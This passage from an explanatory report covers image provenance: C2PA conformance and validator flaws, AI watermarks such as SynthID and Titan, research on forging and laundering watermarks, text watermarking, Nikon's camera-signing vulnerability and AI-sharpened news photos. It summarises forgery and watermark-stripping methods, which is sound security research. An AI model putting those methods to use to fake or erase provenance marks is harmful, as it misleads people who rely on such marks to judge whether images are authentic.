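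The conformance programme opened in June 2025. It is supposed to ensure that products create, sign and read manifests correctly and protect them properly. In *Raising the bar for trust*, the Content Authenticity Initiative compared the programme to the schemes that certify Bluetooth and Wi-Fi devices. But Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), a summary of a talk by Scott Perry, reported that in the first phase companies would simply declare that their products met the requirements, because audits were complex and C2PA wanted to start quickly.

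The programme began with two security levels, and November slides from LF Decentralized Trust (2025) describe four. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, the highest level a product can reach depends on the security of its overall design, though a particular copy may get a lower one. The issuer writes the level into the signing certificate.

These levels help protect against the kind of key theft that compromised the Canon and Nikon systems, but they give much less assurance about inputs. An editing program with the highest level can still open a JPEG with no history, and the correct entry for that file is still "unknown". A camera can give somewhat more assurance if it also secures the path from the sensor to the signing chip, though it can still photograph a print.

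Golaszewski and colleagues call C2PA a promising idea but advise against relying on it yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. They object partly because some validators accept revoked certificates, which is a separate problem from unknown inputs. As for inputs, their advice applies more strongly to a picture whose history begins with an unknown parent than to one with an unbroken chain back to a camera.

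### The tools that do not take part

The founders' case for C2PA depends on wide adoption. In the 2022 announcement, an Adobe scientist called broad adoption critical to establishing "a system of verifiable integrity on the internet". C2PA appeals to newsrooms because the record passes from the photographer's camera through the picture desk to the website, even though the programs come from different companies. C2PA says it preferred established standards so that existing systems could adopt Content Credentials easily. The specification is also free of licence fees.

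Taking part still costs money, and C2PA notes that the price of a certificate may vary with the issuer and the security level. The developer of a small free editing program can write manifests that are Valid, but the manifests will not be Trusted by default without an approved product and a listed certificate.

The chain also breaks at the first tool that does not follow the standard. If such a program edits the protest photograph and discards the manifest, the next program has to record an unknown parent. If it keeps the old manifest but changes the pixels, the hash no longer matches and validation fails. A genuine photograph can therefore end up with a worse provenance record than a synthetic one that somebody has only opened and saved in an approved editor.

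People who can't or don't want to use approved tools may be at a disadvantage. The World Privacy Forum observes that the absence of C2PA data can count against a file when people use the system to judge trustworthiness. Someone who films a protest on an old phone could get a valid signature by running the footage through an approved program, but the camera's part of the footage's history would still be unknown.

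## AI watermarks placed on real photographs, from 2023

A C2PA record can list all of an image's inputs, though a tool may leave most of the list blank, while an AI watermark holds little more than an identification number. Several large AI companies now watermark every image their tools return. Many of these images started as real photographs, because photo apps now include AI editing.

### How edited photographs came to carry the mark

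Google announced SynthID in August 2023. Some watermarks are built into a particular AI model and affect how it generates pictures, so a company with many models needs many watermarks and detectors. Google wanted a single system for all its present and future models, so it chose an encoder that runs on finished pictures. Engineers can update the encoder or switch it off without changing the model. Gowal and colleagues expected watermarking to help against misinformation mainly because all of the company's AI pictures would carry the same mark.

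This choice also shaped the training. Let x be a picture, f the encoder and g the detector, which should return +1 for a marked picture and −1 for an unmarked one. In the simplest version, training searches for the f and g that give the lowest average value of

loss(g(f(x)), +1) + loss(g(x), −1)

where the loss measures how wrong the detector's answer is, and f(x) must stay so close to x that people can't see the difference. The same x appears in both terms. The detector has to separate a picture from its own marked copy, and it can't do that by checking whether the picture looks synthetic. Gowal and colleagues knew that a system trained specifically for AI pictures could perform better, but they wanted one that would suit any future model. The resulting encoder also works on photographs.

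This made little practical difference while the encoder ran only on pictures that a model had made from written prompts. In February 2025, Google's *We’re bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* announced that Google Photos would also start using SynthID to mark pictures that users had edited with Reimagine, one of the app's generative AI tools. Google warned that some edits, such as changing the colour of a small flower in the background, might be too small for SynthID to label and detect.

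OpenAI says it first added signed C2PA metadata to images "created and edited" by its DALL·E 3 model, so edited images carried it too.

Edits are worth marking because someone who uses AI to put a knife in a protester's hand can mislead people as badly as someone who generates the whole scene. But the same rule also applies to a photograph from which someone erased a litter bin.

### Who uses SynthID now

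On 19 May 2026, OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* announced that images from ChatGPT, the programming tool Codex and the company's developer interface would carry SynthID watermarks as well as C2PA records. OpenAI added SynthID to supported audio on 31 July and extended its provenance work to text in the EU on 5 October.

A week after OpenAI's announcement, Google DeepMind (2026) put the total at more than 100 billion pieces of content. It named OpenAI, the voice company ElevenLabs and the Korean internet company Kakao as partners, following Nvidia. According to InfoQ (2026), Nvidia will use SynthID in its Cosmos model.

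In June, Apple (2026) said that pictures adjusted with Apple Intelligence in its Photos app would automatically carry a hidden SynthID watermark. One of the new features improves a picture's composition after it is taken. Apple's decision probably matters more for laundering than OpenAI's, because people usually use a photo library's tools to edit their own photographs. As more photo apps adopt the mark, it becomes weaker evidence that a picture is synthetic.

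Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* describes the tool as a way to identify content that AI has generated "(or altered)", and says that anyone can now use the detector. OpenAI also has a public checker, which it presents as a way to help answer the question "Was this generated with AI?" A sample image result in OpenAI's developer documentation lists the issuer of the C2PA record, the model and the time of generation, but doesn't describe an input.

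When OpenAI's checker finds no mark, OpenAI draws no firm conclusion, because people can strip marks. Positive results need similar care, because SynthID has already turned up on real news photographs. InfoQ reports that Google offers businesses a detection service for uses such as sorting feeds and preventing insurance fraud. An insurer that treats every hit as a fake could wrongly suspect a driver who used an AI tool to improve the framing of a photo of a dented door.

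### The Titan watermark

In 2024, a watermark meant for edits made by Amazon's Titan Image Generator could end up on photographs that no model had edited. Titan could generate pictures from prompts or alter pictures that users supplied, for example by removing an object. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, found that Titan watermarked the whole picture in both cases. In one test, Titan removed a man in a green jacket from a photograph and left the rest of the scene unchanged, but the watermark covered the entire picture.

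So far, HiddenLayer's researchers had used only an ordinary feature, which put an AI mark on every part of a mostly real photograph. They then extracted the mark and placed it on the original photograph, which still showed the man. Amazon's detection service reported the watermark with high confidence, the highest of its three grades. Titan had never produced that picture, so this was mark forgery. The researchers could also remove the mark from pictures that Titan had generated.

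Moving the mark to an unrelated photograph was harder, because Titan's watermark followed the edges of objects and did not carry over well to a picture with different outlines. Gowal and colleagues built a similar protection into SynthID by training it so that a mark taken from one picture should rarely work on another. This kind of protection did little to stop HiddenLayer, which wanted to put Titan's mark on the same photograph it came from.

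Gowal and colleagues also warn that attacks become much simpler for someone who has both the original and the marked copy of a picture, especially when the encoder runs after generation. A company that only generates pictures can keep the unmarked originals on its own servers, but one that edits pictures receives the originals from its users.

Amazon changed Titan on 13 September 2024, after HiddenLayer reported the problem privately. Titan now marks only the areas it has modified, including in pictures that came from elsewhere. Amazon said this should prevent people from extracting a mark and applying it to arbitrary images. HiddenLayer confirmed that Amazon had fixed the flaws.

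### What marking only the altered area gives up

After the change, the mark corresponds much more closely to what the model did. If Titan erases the litter bin from the protest photograph, only the patch where the bin stood should carry the watermark. If a newspaper crops out that patch, the remaining picture has no AI mark, which is correct because the model changed nothing in it. A forger who starts from a small edit also has much less of the mark to work with.

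The drawback is that a small edit leaves only a small watermark. HiddenLayer had usually been able to detect the old watermark in pieces as small as 32 by 32 pixels, so a small patch may be enough at first. But a patch of that size is easy to lose when a website shrinks the picture, and Google's warning about the flower suggests that its tool has trouble with small edits too. An edit can be important even if it changes very few pixels, such as one that erases a gun from a police officer's hand.

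The fix also needs a detector that returns a map of the marked area, because a single confidence level for the whole picture still can't distinguish an erased litter bin from an invented protest. Gowal and colleagues mention a research system, Watermark Anything, that can mark individual areas and has such a detector.

Like C2PA's list of altered regions, a partial mark does not help when a model redraws the entire photograph.

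### Forging a mark from one picture

HiddenLayer had to use Titan to obtain the mark. Later in 2024, researchers at Ruhr University Bochum forged another type of watermark without access to the generator, working from one picture it had made.

Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. A company can hide a pattern in the starting noise. Researchers call this a semantic watermark because the pattern affects larger features of the picture, such as the arrangement of objects. To detect it, the company runs the process backwards to estimate the starting noise, then looks for the pattern. These watermarks survive compression and filtering well. They also need no extra training, which makes them attractive to companies.

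*Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can run the image-generation process backwards without a secret, using an unrelated model, even one with a different architecture. From a single watermarked picture, the attacker could transfer the watermark to a real photograph or generate a new picture that carried it. The attacks worked on the two main semantic watermarking schemes, Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading, with generators including SDXL and FLUX.1. A stricter detection threshold did not stop them.

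In the paper's illustration, a user named Alice asks a service for a picture of a diving cat and posts it online. An attacker transfers the cat picture's watermark to a photograph of the moon landing. The service's detector then wrongly identifies the photograph as an image its model generated for Alice. Kutter and colleagues copied older kinds of watermarks between pictures in 2000, but those marks did not identify a customer.

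These results concern watermarks in the starting noise, so they don't show that anyone can forge SynthID in the same way.

### A watermark that reports forgeries

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Reject and Report*, argue that rejecting forged pictures is not enough. SemBind, an earlier defence, ties the watermark to the picture's content, so a transferred mark often fails to verify. The detector then treats the forgery as an ordinary unmarked picture, so the company never learns that somebody is forging its mark.

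Their system, Tripwire-WM, exploits an unused part of the starting noise. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the noise is a list of 16,384 numbers, and each number z has a sign σ and a size |z|:

z = σ · |z|

Tripwire-WM builds on two watermarks, PRC and Gaussian Shading++, that affect only the signs of the noise values. It uses their sizes to store a 128-bit summary of what the picture shows. Unlike an ordinary hash, this summary should stay nearly the same for pictures of similar scenes. A forger who reuses the noise from a watermarked picture also copies that picture's summary. If the summary describes a cat and the new picture shows the moon landing, the mismatch is positive evidence of forgery.

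The summary has to describe a picture that the generator has not yet made, so the system first makes a draft, summarises it, writes the summary into the noise and generates the final picture from the same prompt. This doubles the time per picture from about 3 to 6 seconds.

The summary must also leave the noise looking random. To store a bit, the generator either keeps a number's size a or replaces it with

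Flip(a) = F⁻¹(1 − F(a))

where F(a) is the share of sizes that fall below a. A size larger than 10 per cent of the others becomes one that is larger than 90 per cent of them. Across the whole list, these swaps leave the distribution of sizes exactly as it was, provided the generator first scrambles the summary with secret random bits. Wang and colleagues prove that nobody without the key can efficiently tell the marked pictures from unmarked ones, as long as the underlying watermark already has that property.

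The detector has four verdicts. "Watermarked" means it accepts the picture, and "Unwatermarked" means it finds no mark. "Forged" means the mark is present but belongs to other content. "Unverified" covers pictures whose mark is readable but whose summary is not, usually because of heavy processing. Only a "Forged" verdict triggers an alert to the company.

The table shows results for two sets of prompts when the forger used the company's own image model, the hardest case for the defence.

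| Detector | New pictures with a forged mark: accepted | Real photographs with a forged mark: accepted | Forgeries reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRC or Gaussian Shading++ alone | 92.2–96.9% | 99–100% | None |
| With SemBind | 16.9–61.4% | 9–55% | None |
| With Tripwire-WM | 1.4–13.4% | 0% | 78.3–94.3% of new pictures, 100% of photographs |

Tripwire-WM accepted at least 99% of genuine marked pictures. After blurring, compression and similar processing, it accepted at least 85.5% of them and wrongly reported no more than 1% as forged. None of the 100 forgeries attempted on real photographs in each setting succeeded, which is encouraging, but a true success rate of 2 or 3% could produce the same result. The sample was small because these forgeries take a long time to make.

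The summary is also coarse. It can distinguish a dog from a cat but not one dog from another, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a forgery showing the same scene with a different person would pass. For the protest photograph, that could be the most important change. In one set of prompts, the system accepted 24 to 27% of forgeries when the new picture's prompt was most similar to the original, and 4% when it was least similar.

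Another weakness is that the program that computes the summary has to stay secret. When the researchers gave a simulated forger full access to it, the detector accepted up to 82.6% of the forgeries. An additional check reduced this to zero, but they did not test it against forgers who knew about it. They also assume that forgers cannot submit pictures to the detector, and say that a public version would have to limit queries. Google and OpenAI have opened their detectors to the public.

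### Who gets the blame

A false AI mark can cast doubt on a real photograph, and it can also make a company look responsible for a picture it had nothing to do with. Gowal and colleagues include the second risk in SynthID's threat model, where a forger attributes a potentially incriminating picture to someone else.

Wang and colleagues tested a version of this, making new pictures with prompts from a benchmark of inappropriate images. A forged mark on such a picture suggests that the company's safety rules failed to stop its model from making it. Without extra protection, the detectors attributed more than nine in ten of these forgeries to the company when the forger used the company's model. A service that records customers in its watermark could also accuse an innocent customer, as in Alice's case.

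Tripwire-WM gives the company some help with its defence. The signs contain a serial number that identifies the genuine picture whose noise the forger reused, so the company can show that the mark came from Alice's cat picture. Wang and colleagues advise against attributing a picture to any user unless the verdict is "Watermarked".

Laundering can lead to the same accusation without a forgery. If an AI editing tool accepts an offensive picture made elsewhere and changes one corner, the company's tool did return the file, and under a whole-picture scheme the company's mark covers all of it. The company's protection here is its content filter. Titan, for example, rejected requests for harmful material and checked its own output, according to HiddenLayer. But such a filter screens for harmful content, so a false picture of a peaceful protest would likely pass.

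### When the generator's own output counts as a forgery

Cryptographers define forgery precisely, and the definition settles whether a laundered file counts. The version in Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025), in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, describes a game between a company and an attacker. The company has a secret key sk for adding the watermark and a public key pk for checking it. It takes a picture x and produces the marked copy x′ = Watermark(sk, x). The attacker receives pk and x′ and has to present some picture x\*. The watermark is unforgeable if, for every x and every efficient attacker,

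Pr[Detect(pk, x\*) = true and x\* ≠ x′] ≤ ε

where ε is a very small number. In words, the attacker should almost never be able to present a different picture that passes the check.

The condition x\* ≠ x′ excludes the company's own output, since an attacker who presents exactly what the generator returned has not forged anything. A working detector must accept x′, so without this condition any attacker could win by handing x′ back, and no watermark could count as unforgeable.

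The definition also applies to every x, regardless of where x came from. If somebody submits a false picture x to an AI editor and publishes the marked result x′, the guarantee does not cover x′. Input laundering therefore does not violate the definition, and even a perfect proof of unforgeability would not make it harder.

Taken literally, the condition is too strict for a robust watermark. If somebody saves x′ at a lower quality, the detector should still accept the new file even though it differs from x′, so an attacker would win just by compressing a picture. Elsewhere, Fairoze and colleagues define a related property so that it excludes all permitted changes to a picture, and unforgeability needs the same exclusion. With that exclusion, the guarantee doesn't cover a laundered picture, even after a website has resized it.

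Stronger definitions let the attacker request marks on many pictures before presenting a forgery. This is closer to a real editing service, where people choose what to upload. But under the standard definition for digital signatures, the attacker wins only with a message the signer never signed, so a picture the service marked on request still doesn't count as a forgery.

*Reject and Report* reaches the same result in a different way. Wang and colleagues model a service that takes prompts, not uploaded photographs, and returns images. They also state that a released picture does not become a forgery if processing preserves its content. If such a service accepted photographs for editing, it would compute the summary from a draft of the edited picture. The final picture would match the summary, and the correct verdict would be "Watermarked".

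Gowal and colleagues suggest a different defence against forgery. The company would store a compact fingerprint of every picture it generates, and a picture would have to match a stored fingerprint as well as carry the mark. This would stop someone from putting the mark on a photograph the service had never handled. A real photograph laundered through the service would still pass, because the service would have stored its fingerprint.

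To cover laundering, a definition would have to restrict x, and the encoder would then need some evidence about x beyond its pixels.

### A detector that anyone can run

Anyone can check a signed C2PA record, but companies generally keep their watermark detectors on their own servers, because publishing a detector would help people attack it. Fairoze and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, asked whether a watermark could be as hard to forge and as easy to check as a signed record, and still survive everyday changes to the file.

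Fairoze and colleagues start with a simple scheme that hides a digital signature in the least important digit of each colour value. The signature is unforgeable and anyone can check it, but it does not survive ordinary changes to the file. Their second scheme uses an embedding, a list of numbers that stays similar when somebody resizes or compresses a picture. The company signs the embedding, then hides both the embedding and the signature in the picture as a watermark. A checker reads them back, verifies the signature and compares the hidden embedding with one newly computed from the picture. Fairoze and colleagues prove that the second scheme is secure if its parts are secure.

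An attacker can defeat current embeddings by making small changes to a picture's pixels. Researchers measured how well several embeddings could separate altered copies from different pictures, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. One of the best scored 0.986 on ordinary pictures but 0.057 after an attack, meaning it was nearly always wrong. An attacker who can give two different pictures similar embeddings can reuse one picture's valid signature on the other.

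Limited space is a smaller obstacle. A common type of signature takes at least 512 bits, and the partner version of SynthID holds 136 bits. Fairoze and colleagues think that better watermarks, or a database that stores the full data, could solve this.

Easy access to a detector also helps people who want to remove a mark. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (Huang, Raffel and colleagues, 2026) describes an author who keeps editing an AI-written text and checking it until the detector finds nothing. The paper proposes detection keys that work only for certain categories of content, so that a conference official could test only papers in one subject. These keys limit who can check which content, but the official still learns nothing about what the author fed into the model.

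### Why copied text carries little of the mark

Text watermarks usually work differently from SynthID's image encoder. A chatbot chooses each token (a word or part of a word) by a weighted random draw. A sampling-based watermark replaces some of that randomness with a secret pattern, which a detector later looks for in the choices. InfoQ (2026) reported in August that a watermark of this type covers Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, along with web and developer services. The watermark does not record the customer's identity or the prompt. According to InfoQ, Google has also built text watermarking into Gemini.

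When someone asks a chatbot to repeat a newspaper article word for word, one token is almost certain at each step, which leaves hardly any random choice in which to hide a pattern. Entropy measures this freedom in bits. A choice between two equally likely tokens has 1 bit of entropy, while a choice between tokens with probabilities of 99.9% and 0.1% has about 0.011. Over 500 tokens, that adds up to 500 bits for the even choices and fewer than 6 for the near-certain ones. Gowal and colleagues note that text with zero entropy automatically goes unmarked, and Huang and colleagues limit their guarantees to prompts that leave the model enough freedom.

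It is much harder to put an AI watermark on unchanged text than on an unchanged picture. SynthID's image encoder can mark a photograph without the model having altered it, but a sampling-based watermark can't easily mark an article that the chatbot merely repeats. If the chatbot rewrites the article, the new wording comes from the model and can carry a strong mark, even though the claims, true or false, came from the person who supplied the text. A student who asks a chatbot to improve the English of their own essay could get back a text that a detector classifies as entirely machine-written.

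Someone can also alter a text after the chatbot has marked it, and a useful text watermark has to survive light editing. In Huang and colleagues' model, the detector can still recover most of the original randomness if the share of changed positions stays below a limit δ, regardless of how the changes affect the meaning. Replacing "safe" with "lethal" in a 300-word leaflet about a medicine changes a third of one per cent of the words. The detector would probably still find the mark, and a reader could blame the chatbot for a statement it never made.

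Wang and colleagues report that text watermarks are open to the same kinds of false attribution as image watermarks. They describe several defences, including embedding a signature in the generated words and linking the watermark to the meaning of the text. Bileve, a system that embeds a signature, labels text as tampered when the watermark is present but the signature fails. That could catch the change to the leaflet. According to Wang and colleagues, its drawback is that it changes the model's word probabilities. A company using such a system would also have to explain to readers that "tampered" can mean someone corrected a spelling mistake.

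## A camera that signed pictures it had not taken

In September 2025 a photographer showed that a new Nikon camera would sign pictures that had reached it through the memory card rather than the lens. Photo-editing software has to work with whatever file somebody gives it, but a camera's maker controls everything between the lens and the signature, so a camera should be better able to certify its input.

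### Nikon's signing service

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released new firmware for the Z6 III, a mirrorless camera. The update included the Nikon Authenticity Service, which added C2PA records to photographs and was meant mainly for media organisations. Nikon (2025) said the records would let users "prove that a photo was taken with a Nikon camera".

The signing feature was officially in beta, though owners could already apply to use it. According to Nikon's *New Setup Menu Item*, a page of the camera's manual, an outside vendor issued the certificates, and owners loaded them into their cameras through Nikon's cloud service.

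Nikon said in its launch notice that pictures edited inside the camera would carry no provenance information. But the camera did sign pictures made with its multiple-exposure function, which photographers use while shooting to blend several frames into one picture.

### Horshack's two pictures

Adam Horshack, a photographer who also tests cameras, owned two Z6 IIIs and had turned on signing in only one. He found that the multiple-exposure function accepted an earlier image as a frame without checking where it came from. In his first demonstration, he photographed a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!" with the non-signing camera, then used that photograph as a frame in the other. The second camera added nothing visible but signed the result as its own photograph, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's online checker accepted the signature, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA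 Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability*.

A few weeks later Horshack got a valid signature on an AI-generated image of a pug in a pilot's uniform flying an airliner. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* noted that this took more effort than the first picture.

The second demonstration was worse for Nikon. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*, the signed pug was an exact digital copy of the AI image. An investigator would not have found a short focusing distance or any other trace of a photographed print or screen.

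### Why nobody had to break the cryptography

ElcomSoft had to extract the signing key to forge Nikon signatures in 2011, but Horshack did not extract a key. The camera correctly hashed the finished picture and signed it with its own key, and nobody changed the file afterwards. A validator that properly checked the hash and signature would have found nothing wrong.

This was input laundering because the camera did produce the signed file, but people wrongly assumed that the picture had come through the lens. In the notation y = F(x, p), they took x to be light from a scene, but the multiple-exposure function also accepted an image file, and the camera treated the blend as an ordinary photograph.

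PetaPixel suggested that the camera could refuse unsigned images in multiple exposures. Horshack proposed that the camera should not sign multiple exposures at all, which is simpler, and most photographers would lose very little by it. Under C2PA's design, the camera could instead list the earlier image as an ingredient of unknown provenance. The record would then be accurate, though a news agency might not find it very useful.

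*Content Inauthentication*, a commentary on the Nikon camera site Z System User, called the trick too convoluted for most people to try, but argued that authentication has to hold up even in such unusual cases. It blamed the fault on Nikon's failure to use reliable outside testers. The dates support this, because Nikon confirmed the fault only eight days after releasing the software. An outsider with two cameras might well have found it before the launch.

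### Suspension and revocation

Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. In a notice reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025), the company promised an update once it had corrected the problem.

The suspension stopped owners from loading new certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing until its owner next connected it to Nikon's cloud service. The manual describes the same weakness in ordinary use. If an owner revokes a certificate but does not reconnect the camera, the camera still displays the certificate as valid.

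Later in September, Nikon emailed users to say it would invalidate the certificates already on their cameras. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* confirmed that this covered every certificate issued so far. Nikon also warned in the email that the credentials on existing pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance". A journalist who had signed a genuine photograph of a protest in the first week lost that proof too.

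Friedman had recommended giving each camera its own key, but that did not help because every Z6 III that signed pictures had the same faulty function. Nikon also could not tell from a signature whether the signed picture had come through the lens.

Revocation works only if validators check for it. PetaPixel reported that the available validation tools did not do so by default, although the code for the check existed. When somebody forced the check, Horshack's pictures correctly failed. Horshack asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source program for reading C2PA records, to make the check automatic. He thought Nikon had done everything it could.

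On 25 August 2026, Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026) noted that Nikon's service was still disabled, almost exactly a year after its launch. Nikon had said it would announce the resumption on its cloud website, but does not appear to have done so since.

Nikon has also been developing a watermark with Agence France-Presse, a project it announced in January 2024. According to heise online, future cameras would add the watermark so that people could check a picture's origin even after its metadata is gone. The watermark would not have stopped Horshack, because a camera that signs a picture it did not take would presumably watermark it too.

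### A formal analysis of C2PA

In April 2026, seven months after Horshack's discovery, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues published their security analysis of C2PA. Most of the team works at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC). Neal Krawetz runs a photo-forensics service and has evaluated C2PA since 2021. Another author, Edward Zieglar, works at the US National Security Agency, which helped write the 2025 government guide to Content Credentials.

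The team studied version 2.2 of the specification, several validators and an early version of the conformance programme. Golaszewski and colleagues judged C2PA against five goals. They found the first two in the specification and added the other three as essential for any such system:

- **Claim integrity:** validators can detect tampering with the signed record.
- **Weak file integrity:** validators can detect changes to the parts of the file that the hash covers.
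- **Timestamp agreement:** the camera and the validator agree on the time stamp.
- **Validator consistency:** validators with the same version of the specification and the same trust lists reach the same verdict.
- **Strong file integrity:** validators can detect a change to any part of the file.

They concluded that C2PA meets none of the five, although in a talk two months earlier they had said that it does achieve its limited goal of making tampering with assertions evident. Both statements can be true, because the cryptography protects the assertions as long as the signing key is secure. If somebody has compromised the key and validators do not check for revocation, that person can sign whatever they like.

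Part of the work was a formal analysis, in which the researchers modelled C2PA's exchanges mathematically and used software to search the model for faults. In this kind of model, an attacker can intercept, replace and recombine messages but cannot break a signature. The software, the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer, works out the essentially different ways an exchange could have gone, given what one participant saw. If the camera and the validator can end up with different values for something they should agree on, the design has a fault that ordinary testing might miss. According to UMBC's *Provenance and Authenticity Standards Assessment Working Group*, the team had previously analysed other security standards, including TLS, which protects web connections.

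The model showed strong agreement between camera and validator on the assertions. Agreement means only that the validator reads the same assertions that the camera signed, so a false assertion counts as agreement too if the camera signed it.

### Dates that somebody can replace

The model did not show agreement on the time stamp. In simplified form, the camera signs the claim, and an independent authority then signs the camera's signature together with the time:

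s = Sign(camera key, claim)

t = Sign(authority key, s and the time)

The time stamp t depends on the signature s, but s does not depend on t. Someone can therefore replace t without changing s, and nothing in the signed data shows that there was an earlier time stamp. Golaszewski and colleagues replaced a picture's time stamp this way, and C2PA validators displayed the new date without noting that it might not be the original.

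An honest authority writes the current time, so its replacement stamp would carry a later date than the original. The later date can still do harm, because if the protest photograph is stamped two weeks after the protest, a government can argue that it was made after the event. The researchers recommend that the signature cover time-stamped assertions, so that nobody could swap them unnoticed.

Files that nobody has attacked can also fail validation as they age. A picture from the Arizona Secretary of State's C2PA pilot passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. US law requires election records to be kept for 22 months.

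### Revoked certificates

The specification makes revocation checks optional, partly for privacy. A validator that does check may only use a protocol called OCSP, which sends a server a query about a particular certificate. That query can reveal which certificate somebody is interested in. C2PA forbids the older alternative, a list of all revoked certificates that a validator could download and search by itself. Golaszewski and colleagues consider this ban a mistake because they think lists protect privacy better.

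C2PA's security considerations allow a signer to fetch the certificate's status at the time of signing, and a record can remain valid after the certificate expires or its issuer revokes it. This makes sense because a photographer's whole archive should not fail validation over a routine revocation. According to Nikon's manual, an owner who resets all the camera's settings also deletes the certificate, and importing a new one revokes the old one.

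But this approach does not suit the Nikon case. The certificate was still valid when Horshack's camera signed the pug picture, so a status check at that moment would have found no problem. Only a later check could show that Nikon had withdrawn its support. Ideally, a validator should reject pictures signed by a faulty camera and keep those from a camera that somebody merely reset. To do that, it needs the issuer's reason for revoking the certificate, and often a reliable signing date.

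Golaszewski and colleagues tested one of Horshack's signed AI pictures more than six months after the revocation, and Adobe's Inspect tool still reported the signature as valid. They date the revocation to November 2025, but PetaPixel reported Nikon's email in September. The email said that Nikon "will" invalidate the certificates, so the revocation may have come some weeks later, though September fits better with an April study that puts the gap at over six months. Either date left months to update validation tools before the test.

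### Validators that disagree

A second validator, Verifieddit, classified the same Nikon picture as invalid. Neither tool reported the revocation. A picture editor who tried both would have received opposite results with no explanation.

Validators are meant to agree only when they use the same trust lists and the same version of the specification, and the team does not say in its summary whether these two tools did. The Nikon picture is therefore better evidence of missing revocation checks than of inconsistency. The researchers also found that validators could disagree about whether a picture was AI-generated.

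Golaszewski and colleagues attribute the contradictions partly to the specification. Claims don't indicate which version of it they follow, validators may ignore malformed fields, and several important features are optional. The conformance programme does little to correct this because, by their account, it certifies products without a technical review.

Adobe's tool accepted the pug but was among those that rejected the unaltered Arizona picture, so readers who relied on it would have trusted the wrong file.

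### A photograph moved to another place

Google's Pixel 10 Pro stores the GPS position in the part of the file that the hash does not cover. Golaszewski and colleagues took a photograph with the phone and changed the recorded position. Proofmode Verify, a conforming validator, did not detect the change and displayed the false position.

This is a serious problem for news photographs. Old pictures of a real event often circulate as pictures of a new one somewhere else, and a false map position beside a valid signature would make such a claim much more convincing without anyone forging the signature or altering the image.

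In their talk, the researchers said that the Pixel 10 complied with C2PA's specification, and C2PA listed the phone at the highest assurance level. Google chose where to put the location, but the standard allowed that choice and did not require the validator to warn readers. The fault also comes from a reasonable aim, since a photographer may need to hide where a source lives, but the freedom to delete a location also lets somebody replace it. The researchers propose additional signatures that would let people remove private details without leaving the rest of the file open to changes.

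### What C2PA and Google changed

C2PA does not appear to have published a direct reply to the study. C2PA (2025) had already said that the system does not judge whether provenance data is "true", but that does not answer the complaints about revocation and time stamps, which concern the record itself.

Golaszewski and colleagues say that Google adopted some of their suggestions in the Pixel 10 Pro, and that C2PA adopted some in version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026. Their summary does not list them. One may concern ordinary camera metadata, because according to the talk, the *initial* Pixel 10 software left important metadata out of the signed claims. Version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their concerns.

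The summary still calls for mandatory revocation checks, time stamps that nobody can replace, protection for the whole file, consistent validators and independent audits. Engineers know how to do most of this, although stricter checks would slow validators somewhat and might make them harder to use offline.

### What would remain after the repairs

Nikon could fix its fault by changing one function, without any change to C2PA's rules. C2PA could require every validator to check for revocation, which would help with this camera and the next faulty one. The two repairs are independent. A Z6 III with no faults would still produce records with replaceable time stamps, and validators would still have accepted Horshack's pug picture on the day he made it, even if C2PA's rules were perfect.

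All five goals concern what happens to a record or file after the camera signs it. The pug picture's record and file were intact, and a reliable time stamp would have shown when the camera signed it. Perfectly consistent validators would all have accepted it. Its signature became suspect only because Horshack told people what he had done. Otherwise, Nikon would have had no reason to revoke anything.

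C2PA bases trust in a record on the identity of its signer. In this case the record correctly identified the signer as a Z6 III, but readers had no way to learn that the camera had received the picture as a file.

Even with both sets of repairs, a photographer could still photograph an image on a good screen. Golaszewski and colleagues suggest connecting C2PA to fact-checking and reputation services, and directing readers to the original source of a file. Viewers can tell without such help that a picture of a pug flying an airliner is fake, but a signed picture of a protest that never happened would be much harder to recognise.

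## Real news photographs that carry an AI mark

Horshack got a camera's signature onto an AI picture. During 2026, fact-checkers repeatedly found the opposite problem, pictures of real events that carried an AI company's watermark, often because someone had asked an AI tool to sharpen a blurry image.

### The Minneapolis frame

On 24 January 2026, federal immigration agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive care nurse. Several people filmed the scene. About a minute into one video, a dark and very blurry frame shows Pretti falling to his knees among the agents, one of whom holds a gun. By the next day, a much sharper version of this frame was spreading on social media.

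In *AI-Altered Image Of Immigration Officers' Scuffle With Alex Pretti*, Thompson (2026) laid the sharp version over the original. In the sharp version, the kneeling agent has no head and no hands. Another agent's hand fills the space where the head should be, detailed enough to show a wedding ring. A boot has turned into a lump of ice.

Enhancement produces such errors because the blurry file lacks the detail people want. If a hand covers 10 by 10 pixels and the tool enlarges it to 100 by 100, the tool has to fill 10,000 pixels using information from 100. Many different sharp hands would shrink to the same 100 pixels, and the AI model supplies one that looks plausible.

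The most harmful confusion was over an object in Pretti's right hand. Other footage showed it was a phone, but some people who saw the sharp version mistook it for a gun. That mistake fitted the government's account, in which officers had fired in self-defence at a man who approached them with a handgun. Thompson notes that an agent had already taken Pretti's gun by the moment shown in the picture.

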